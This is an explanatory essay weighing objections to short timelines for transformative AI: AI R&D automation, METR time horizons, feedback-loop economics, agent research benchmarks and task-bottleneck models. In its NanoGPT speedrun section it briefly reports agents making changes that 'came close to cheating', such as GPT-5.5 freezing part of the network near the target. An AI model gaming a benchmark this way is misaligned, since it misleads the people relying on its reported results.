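# Objections to short timelines for transformative AI, and which remain unanswered

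## The case for short timelines and the feedback loop behind it

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Forecasters call their estimates of when it will arrive "timelines", and a short timeline is one of only a few years. Many short timelines depend on AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Progress would then start to speed itself up, and extrapolating from earlier years would underestimate later progress.

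The idea goes back at least to 1965, when I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". AI companies now report that parts of this process are under way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

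### The argument, step by step

1. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete grows exponentially.
2. AI research consists of such tasks, so AI systems come to do it, including projects that take a person months.
3. A company can run as many copies of a system as its computers allow. One expert-level system therefore amounts to a huge research workforce.
4. That workforce builds better successors, which form a larger and abler workforce, which builds better successors again.
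5. The systems that come out of this process transform the world outside the laboratory.

The evidence that AI models can complete increasingly long tasks comes mainly from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR wanted one scale for the weak models of 2019 and the much stronger ones that followed. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from bits of software work that take a person a few seconds to research problems that can take an expert eight hours, and rated each task by how long a skilled human needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a model with a twelve-hour horizon fails half the tasks that take a skilled human twelve hours, and it need not run for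 twelve hours itself.

Jack Clark's essay *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) gives the time horizons in round numbers, though Clark co-founded Anthropic and so has a stake in the subject. GPT-3.5 managed about 30 seconds in 2022, GPT-4 four minutes in 2023, o1 forty minutes in 2024, GPT-5.2 about six hours in 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 about twelve hours in early 2026. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time at roughly seven months at first and about three months since 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes the recent pace as tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. It also predicts that the pace will drop again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computation, presumably because a share that is already large cannot keep multiplying.

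The projected time horizon depends heavily on the doubling time. If the horizon starts at twelve hours in February 2026 and doubles every seven months, it reaches about 190 hours by June 2028, a little over one working month. Doubling every four months gives about 1,500 hours, or nine working months, and doubling every three months gives nearly four working years. Chan and colleagues read their own trend cautiously, tentatively concluding only that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028. Whether METR's tasks resemble real research closely enough for any of these figures to apply to it is a separate dispute.

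Chan and colleagues give three reasons to expect AI research to be automated before law or accounting: the work is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. Clark argues that researchers spend much of their day on tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, and that the field advances mostly because people scale something up, see what breaks and engineer a fix.

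### Twenty million researchers

The size of the automated workforce comes from a division that Chan and colleagues set out in their supplementary materials. A token is the unit of text, a word or a piece of one, that a language model generates. Inference compute is the computation that runs trained models, including models that act as researchers. OpenAI alone has enough of it to generate on the order of $10^{13}$ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models put out about $5\times10^{5}$ tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which stands in for one day of a researcher's work. So:

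$$\frac{10^{13}\ \text{tokens per day}}{5\times10^{5}\ \text{tokens per researcher-day}} = 2\times10^{7}\ \text{researchers}$$

Chan and colleagues assume their estimate of tokens per researcher-day could be ten times too high or too low, which gives the equivalent of between 2 million and 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies currently employ.

The estimate assumes that expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's, but they might well need more. If a system reached expert level only by generating a hundred times as many tokens, the estimate would fall from twenty million researchers to 200,000. That is still a lot, and the compute needed per researcher would have to rise about two-thousandfold to bring the number down to ten thousand. Two other weaknesses seem at least as serious. The estimate divides by the tokens a model uses in a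 run, whether or not the run produces a good day's research, and it assumes that all of OpenAI's inference compute goes to research, leaving none for paying customers.

### How the loop feeds itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of how a large workforce leads to accelerating progress. Training compute is the computation that goes into the model a company finally releases, while experimental compute is what researchers use to test ideas. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute is needed to reach a fixed level of capability, and it rises as methods improve. As a simple gauge, the paper reports that the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Capability is harder to quantify. Besides the time horizon, forecasters use the Epoch Capabilities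 Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research institute Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the ECI's growth in August 2026 at 15 points a year.

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent. Write $A$ for algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ for the rate at which researchers improve it, and $C$ for AI capability. Better algorithms make a more capable model, and a more capable model finds better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop, and its strength is the product of the two elasticities along it. There is also a direct effect, since past discoveries make the next ones easier or (more often) harder. If human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed, progress keeps speeding up only when

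$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

In an invented example, 1% more efficiency yields 0.8% more capability, and 1% more capability yields 0.9% faster discovery. The core loop then contributes 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9), so the direct effect has to contribute more than 0.28 to bring the sum above one, where acceleration sustains itself. If the sum is exactly one, growth stays exponential at a constant rate, and if it is below one, growth gradually fizzles out. Good's 1965 argument omits this condition, but the sum could be below one even if AI did all AI research.

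For full automation, Chan and colleagues use another quantity, the returns to research effort, $r$: how many times AI software doubles in quality for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1. This condition is equivalent to the one on total elasticity. Chan and colleagues write software growth as $dA/dt = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$, where $E$ is research labour, $\lambda$ measures how much adding labour speeds up progress, and $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When AI does all the research, $E$ grows in proportion to $A$. The total elasticity is then $1-\beta+\lambda$, which exceeds one exactly when $r=\lambda/\beta$ does.

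Any of these numbers could change, and many objections amount to saying that they will fall. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If σ between researchers and experimental compute is below 1, twenty million researchers sharing an unchanged stock of chips soon add very little, because the shortage of chips limits progress. If σ is above 1, enough clever researchers can make up for the missing chips.

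Authors also mean different things by "intelligence explosion". Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use the phrase only for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. A literal infinity is impossible, as Chan and colleagues note, because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. That objection refutes only the mathematical version. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of the dramatic kind, produced by better software alone on a fixed stock of hardware. Software gets this attention because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas new chips and factories take years.

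In the last step of the argument, Chan and colleagues expect an explosion to bring medical cures, and perhaps atom-by-atom manufacturing, years or decades sooner. But they grant that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

### Who expects what, and when

Forecasters rarely predict the same event, so comparing their dates requires knowing how each one defines its milestone. The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks several milestones. An automated coder exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive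 tasks. Clark's milestone is a frontier model that trains its successor without human involvement.

The group's simplest method, from its August 2026 update, extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI use raises a researcher's or a laboratory's output. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put the uplift in coding at 2, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives 2030. Extrapolations from time horizons and from company revenue gave similar dates, which the group found mildly encouraging.

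Forecasts jumped after METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's newest forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a figure by November was below 4%.

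Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the move is in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) | Automated coder | Left unclear at the time | Median mid-2028 (earlier: late 2029) |
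| Halstead, AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | Development as fast as is technically feasible | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
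| Clark, May 2026 | Frontier model trains its own successor | None stated | 30% for 2027, about 60% by end of 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Later if companies or governments slow development | Somewhat under 50% for 2027 |

These sources are not independent of one another. The two November forecasts both respond to the METR report, and Clark is a co-author of Chan and colleagues' paper. The METR report is itself uncertain evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreement within METR's team. A forecast that moves this far because of one report with such a wide range could move back, although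 this time the AI Futures Project was surprised by progress that was faster than its models allowed.

### What would answer an objection

Objections to short timelines come in three kinds. Some critics say that automation will come later than forecast, because AI systems do worse at real research than on tests, or because humans will keep doing certain research tasks. Others accept that automation will come but deny that progress will then accelerate, because ideas get harder to find, compute or data runs short, or long training runs limit how fast progress can go. A third group accepts that progress will accelerate inside AI companies but expects the rest of the world to change slowly, because hospitals, factories and regulators won't keep up.

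An objection that only lowers estimates of AI's ability by a constant factor is weak, because exponential growth makes up the difference. Suppose METR's time horizons overstate what AI can do in real research by a factor of ten. Making up that gap would take 3.3 doublings, which is about thirteen months if the horizon doubles every four months and just under two years if it doubles every seven. To defeat the case for short timelines, a critic has to show that the growth itself slows, or that some input stays scarce and nothing can replace it. Likewise, a proponent who describes a way around a bottleneck has to give some reason to think it would relieve the bottleneck enough.

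Argument alone can settle some objections. For instance, an objection that assumes AI must invent a new paradigm fails if ordinary engineering is enough to keep the loop going. Settling most of the others requires measurements held by a few companies. Cunningham and colleagues list the biggest gaps: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows in the laboratories, how the laboratories divide research spending among people, data, experimental compute and inference, and what share of technical advances AI produces. From public data, they roughly estimate that the loop is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger. Until companies publish the missing figures, an objection can be wrong and still go unanswered for lack of data.

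## What AI agents can and cannot yet do in AI research

AI agents are models that run code and use other tools by themselves, sometimes for days. Critics dispute an assumption behind the case for short timelines, that AI research consists of the kind of tasks METR measures. Somebody else chooses the goal of a benchmark task, and usually a program scores the result, but a researcher has to decide what is worth trying, what would count as evidence and when to give up. If agents are improving mainly at work that a program can score, benchmark trends overstate their research ability.

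A constant overstatement of agents' abilities would push the forecast dates back only a little, so the objection holds only if agents improve much more slowly at some part of research than on the benchmarks, or don't improve at it at all.

### How far the time horizon can be trusted

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation derives a time horizon by fitting a logistic curve to a model's results. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ the model's time horizon, the curve has the form

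$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At $t=h$ the model succeeds half the time, whatever the value of $\beta$. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that $\beta$ is 1 and the horizon is twelve hours. The model then reaches 80% success on three-hour tasks, and it reaches 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. Fifty per cent is a low bar for research, where a mistake in an early step can ruin everything after it.

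Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% has a modest effect on the forecasts. In this example, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so it lags by two doublings, or eight months if horizons double every four months. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the trend looks the same at 80% reliability.

The shortage of long tasks is a worse problem. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could inflate its score by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. The count of 14 comes from the first version of METR's measurement, which it used for models up to November 2025, and may have changed since. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which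 is near the limit of what it can measure without new tasks. The evidence is therefore weakest for the newest part of the trend, which forecasters care about most.

Horizons also vary widely by type of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks and found domains where AI could replace humans only on tasks that take seconds or minutes. METR thought horizons in these domains might still reach days or weeks within five years, although many of its estimates lay outside the range of task lengths in the data. If research judgement lagged by five years, a forecast of transformative AI for 2028 would be wrong.

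### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that gives a model a bug report from a real open-source project and runs automated tests on its fix. In March, METR (2026) studied how useful passing fixes are to the people who maintain such projects. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which shows how noisy such decisions are, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68.

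Even after that correction, acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points below the test scores. Roughly half the AI fixes that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project. Some were just badly written, but others failed to fix the bug or broke other code.

The study is much less informative about growth. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which makes the estimate almost uninformative. METR does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a fix after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Many Anthropic employees believe Claude's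 code has since matched the quality of human code, though their belief is weaker evidence than a blind review.

### Speeding up a training run

Agents have a harder time with problems that skilled people have already worked on extensively. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

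In July, METR (2026) used the speedrun to introduce the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a human and an agent would make equal progress. Below that budget the agent is better value, and above it the human is. If an agent gains $g(x)$ per cent from $x$ dollars, and a human needs $c$ dollars for each 1%, the expenditure horizon $x^*$ solves

$$g(x^*) = \frac{x^*}{c}$$

To estimate $c$, METR asked two prolific contributors about six of their records. These had taken about 142 hours and produced a total speed-up of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind all the changes, raised those estimates because the model had guessed too low on the six records, and settled on 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The true cost could be a good deal higher, because one contributor had spent another 500 hours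 or so over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, and the figures for individual records leave out that time.

METR then had six models try to improve on record 78, which trains in about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 on its own tokens and on chips over five days. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their solutions. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best with a speed-up of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. METR considers this equal to one or two human contributions to the speedrun, which took about $250,000 worth of human labour in total.

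The dollar figures depend heavily on $c$, as METR's own check makes clear. Dividing each horizon by the assumed human cost recovers the gain the agent had made by that point:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8: horizon (implied gain) | GPT-5.5: horizon (implied gain) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 (0.12%) | $160 (0.16%) |
| $2,500 | $3,300 (1.32%) | $2,300 (0.92%) |
| $10,000 | $14,400 (1.44%) | $9,400 (0.94%) |

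The horizon of Opus 4.8 ranges from $120 to $14,400 depending on a guess about human labour, but its progress stalls whatever the guess. Spending another $11,000 after the first $3,300 would add about a tenth of a percentage point, an estimate that rests partly on extrapolation because $14,400 exceeds the nominal budget. METR thinks its setup wasted money because agents with constant access to 32 chips ran too many experiments. A better setup would reduce the cost, but METR doubts that it would raise the maximum speed-up.

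The speedrun's maintainer would accept about 60% of the speed-up that Opus 4.8 found and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer described the agents' work in general as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but was impressed by one change, GPT-5.5's overhaul of how the program loads data. Some changes came close to cheating. For instance, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the model had almost reached the target.

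These results may already be out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, Opus 5 scored 30.2%, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8. METR's test also covers only agents working alone, and a researcher working with an agent might do better than either would alone.

### Why agents stall

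METR based the expenditure horizon partly on an explanation of this pattern by two of its own researchers. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. Humans can reach any apple, though slowly. Agents pick faster for the same money but reach only the lower part of the tree, which holds a share $\lambda$ of the apples. If $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which each finds apples, then

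$$\text{apples remaining} = \lambda e^{-r_Hx_H-r_Ax_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_Hx_H}$$

Spending on agents shrinks only the first term. However large $x_A$ gets, the high apples in the second term remain until a human picks them. So running an agent twice does not give twice as much progress as running it once.

Suppose that agents can reach 30% of the apples and pick ten times as fast as humans per dollar. In the model, a laboratory should at first spend everything on agents. It should stop when the next dollar would pick as many apples if spent on humans, which happens once the agents have picked about 74% of the apples they can reach, or 22% of the whole tree. Humans then continue at the same proportional rate as before, so the agents have moved progress ahead once without making it permanently faster. The next generation of agents reaches higher and produces another jump.

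The model explains two results that seem to conflict. Whenever Anthropic releases an AI model, it tests how much the AI can speed up code that trains a small AI system, with the correctness checks fixed in advance. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. On NanoGPT, the best agent found a speed-up of 1.5%. The difference in starting code probably explains more of this gap than the difference in AI models. Anthropic warns that the speed-up on its test depends on how much room for improvement the code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training. The NanoGPT code had already been through 78 records, at least one of them AI-generated, so most of the easy improvements were gone.

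Agents have found improvements that experts missed. Cunningham and Shetty cite an experiment in which AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to his training code over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut the time to train a GPT-2-level model by about 11%. But the AI-assisted speedrun records that Cunningham and Shetty examined came from routine engineering, and each cut training time by only about 1%. Muon, a human-invented method for updating a model during training, cut it by 21% and was later used to train models thousands of times larger.

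The apple-picking model is a weaker objection to short timelines than it first appears. Cunningham and Shetty show that agents that pick only low apples can still start a self-sustaining loop if each generation's harvest raises the next generation's reach by more than the last one did. In terms of time horizons, each doubling must improve the agents' research enough to produce more than one further doubling in their successors. Whether this happens depends on how many easy improvements remain and how fast $\lambda$ rises, and nobody has measured either across AI research as a whole. The current value of agents is also unclear, since Cunningham and Shetty put it at about a week of professional labour in one passage and around a month in another.

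The model also leaves out some things that could help agents. For example, it assumes that human discoveries don't create new easy improvements, but they surely do. A new training method has settings to tune, and agents tune settings well.

### Open-ended questions

Speeding up a program is only part of research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions with no score to improve. Each agent wrote a paper on the central question of one of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The submitted papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

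The two questions were how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect shifts in the data given to AI models that work on tables. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credits for chips and full internet access.

On a six-point scale, the personas paper got 2 and the data-shift paper got 1, which are both clear rejections. The engineering went surprisingly well. The agents debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results with almost no technical help. Before the study, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first ideas also resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

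Their next steps were much worse. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploring different approaches but settled on one after five. The data-shift agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours, after small tests that couldn't have been conclusive. It had 110 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach, and it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. Both agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that human graders later found. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

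Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-shift experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding system to check whether the first agent's failure was due to the model or the software around it. The new agent found a real dataset, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial shifts. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test its best one properly. Like the first agent, it made no novel contribution.

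Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some leading members of the team have publicly said runaway self-improvement is unlikely any time soon. They did, however, give the agents a 24-hour extension, and their collaborators' median estimate of the chance of a weak acceptance or better was 30%, so they expected failure but didn't rule out success. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The result is good evidence about the agents of mid-2026 but little evidence about how fast they are improving.

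Proponents of short timelines might reply that if AI reviewers can already recognise bad research, companies could use their verdicts to train agents that do better research. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility, but they can't confirm it from two bad papers, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Other AI-written papers have passed peer review. Sakana AI's research pipeline, AI Scientist-v2, generated its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the manuscripts. Of three submitted to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference, one scored above the acceptance threshold. Chan and colleagues count this as an early proof of concept, but it's a fairly weak one, because workshops have lower standards than the main conference and conference review is itself inconsistent. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, the results implied that a second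 round of review would reject about half of the papers accepted in the first. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

### Research judgement

Anthropic's best example of autonomous research comes from AI safety. The question was whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The weak model's own performance sets a floor, and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers sets a ceiling. The score is the share of the gap recovered:

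$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week, while a group of Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents also had a score to measure their progress by, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked.

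Anthropic also tried to measure judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It then showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestion was judged better in 51% of cases in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's in 64% in April 2026.

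Anthropic picked those moments because the human had chosen badly. On 127 other moments where the human's move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose both rates hold for Mythos Preview, and let $w$ be the share of ordinary research decisions that resemble the first set. Its overall win rate is then $0.64w + 0.20(1-w)$, which passes 50% only if $w$ is above about 0.68, meaning that researchers choose badly more than two-thirds of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is still the most direct evidence that the models' judgement is improving, although the judge is also a Claude model.

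Newer models still trail human researchers on some tasks. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. This counts slightly against the view that agents have mastered the engineering and lack only taste. Diagnosing a failed experiment takes both, since the researcher has to guess at causes and choose tests that distinguish them.

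Anthropic concedes that people are still better than Claude at picking worthwhile problems, judging whether a result is reliable and knowing when to abandon an approach. It replies, much as Clark does, that most progress in AI is incremental, and adds that taste may be another skill that models fail at for a while and then acquire. That is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it. No published test shows an agent choosing a question whose answer goes on to improve a frontier model, or finding a method as widely useful as Muon. There is also no good demonstration of an agent abandoning several days of failed work and returning with a better approach. METR's November finding that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic doesn't show that agents have these skills, because agents that only carry out human ideas quickly could also produce a speed-up. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run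 their test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. If one of those agents wrote a paper that the original authors would accept, the objection would be much weaker.

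## Research tasks that stay with humans

If agents can run experiments but can't choose good questions, AI research still needs people for part of the work. How much this slows progress depends on whether research tasks complement each other. An experiment needs an idea, working code and somebody who can interpret the result, and better code does not make up for a bad idea. When every task is necessary, making one of them much faster mostly moves the delay to another.

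Computer scientists know the simplest version of this as Amdahl's law. If a share $p$ of a job becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Making 90% of a job a thousand times faster makes the whole job only 9.9 times faster, and speeding up that 90% even more can't get it past ten. At Anthropic, human review has already become the constraint as Claude has written more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

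But Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part's speed and size stay fixed. A company whose programmers no longer write code can move them to reviewing it, and AI may later take over some of the reviewing too. A fair objection based on the law has to allow for both changes.

### A ceiling on research output

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, provides such a version. AI can do a share $\alpha$ of research tasks, only humans can do the rest, and $L$ is the amount of human research labour. The elasticity of substitution σ now applies to tasks. At σ = 0, research needs them in fixed proportions, and at higher values, plenty of one task partly makes up for a shortage of another. Even with unlimited automated labour, research output cannot exceed

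$$\bar{R} = L(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

When AI can do 90% of the tasks, all the human researchers move to the remaining 10%, which then gets ten times as much human labour as before. If σ is 0, output can therefore rise to at most ten times what the humans would produce alone. If σ is 0.61, the exponent is about 2.56 and the limit rises to about 370 times.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
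|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times human output | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

Nobody has estimated σ for AI research. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, and considers values from 0 to 0.83. At 0.83, the ceiling with 90% automation would be about 760,000 times human output. So the last tenth of the work could constrain output severely or hardly at all, depending on σ.

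Actual output would be below the ceiling, because automated labour is limited too. With a thousand automated researchers for every human, 90% automation and σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's model gives about 207 times human output. Progress would speed up by less than that, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling research output made progress about 1.4 times faster (an invented figure, equivalent to $\lambda=0.5$), 207 times the output would make it about 14 times faster.

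### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli's model never reaches full automation, but progress in it can still keep accelerating, because the ceiling rises as AI takes over more tasks. Let $A$ now stand for the general level of AI technology, and $\nu$ for the output that AI gets from a unit of inference compute on tasks it can already do. Then

$$1-\alpha = A^{-\mu}, \qquad \nu = cA^{\eta}$$

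where $c$ is a constant. When $A$ rises by 1%, the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by $\mu$ per cent, and output per unit of compute grows by $\eta$ per cent. As before, $\lambda$ measures how much extra research labour speeds up progress, and $\beta$ how fast ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips, a software intelligence explosion requires both

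$$\frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1$$

Tadepalli calls the left-hand ratio the capability returns. It is the number of times the ceiling doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The other ratio, the efficiency returns, is the number of times the supply of automated labour doubles for each doubling of that effort.

In the long run, the lower of the efficiency and capability returns determines whether progress accelerates. If only the efficiency returns exceed one, automated work becomes abundant but is increasingly held up by the tasks only people can do. If only the capability returns exceed one, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same chips have to be divided among them. The automated workforce then stays the same size and can't keep up as ideas get harder to find.

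### What the estimates show

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of output per unit of compute by the growth rate of research labour. For the first rate, Tadepalli pools four published estimates, giving half the weight to one based on how quickly open models have reduced the compute they need to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. The pooled estimate is that output per unit of compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Staff at frontier companies grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and the ratio of the logarithms of these two factors is 1.07.

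The capability returns are harder to estimate, since no public list shows which research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses time horizons instead, assuming that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. The automated share then depends on how researchers' hours divide between short and long tasks. In METR's task collection, the share of hours in tasks longer than $T$ falls roughly as $T^{-1.31}$ for $T$ above four hours, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that humans still do. Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the growth in horizons to software, because an explosion on fixed hardware can't rely on more training compute. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

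The uncertainty is large. Across 200,000 random combinations of the inputs, the 95% interval is 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability returns and 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency returns. Both exceed one in 49% of the combinations.

The 49% figure is the share of draws that produce an explosion, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of one. The draws come from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and other reasonable ranges would give another percentage. The data are also weak and come from different periods. The staff figures mostly cover the years since late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025. The four efficiency estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

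The model also includes only inference compute. A shortage of training or experimental compute could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held, and experimental compute may be one of the biggest bottlenecks.

Taken at face value, the estimates weaken the objection that human tasks will hold AI research back. Efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of draws. Too little progress in capability is the only obstacle in 7% of draws, and both conditions fail in another 7%. Setting σ to 0 alone reduces the capability returns only from 3.45 to about 1.35, and fitting the spread of task lengths from one hour upwards instead of four alone reduces them to about 1.37. Both changes together reduce them to roughly 0.5.

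This calculation assumes AI can do any task that is short enough. Deciding which of three research directions to pursue might take an experienced researcher an afternoon. By Tadepalli's assumption, a model with a twelve-hour horizon can already do it, although this is the sort of decision critics say AI can't make. The fit also depends on just 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which takes 18.5 hours. The capability returns measure only how fast AI is taking over longer tasks like METR's, which have a clear scope and need little outside context. They could be high even if some other kind of task stayed with humans for decades.

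### Growth spurts

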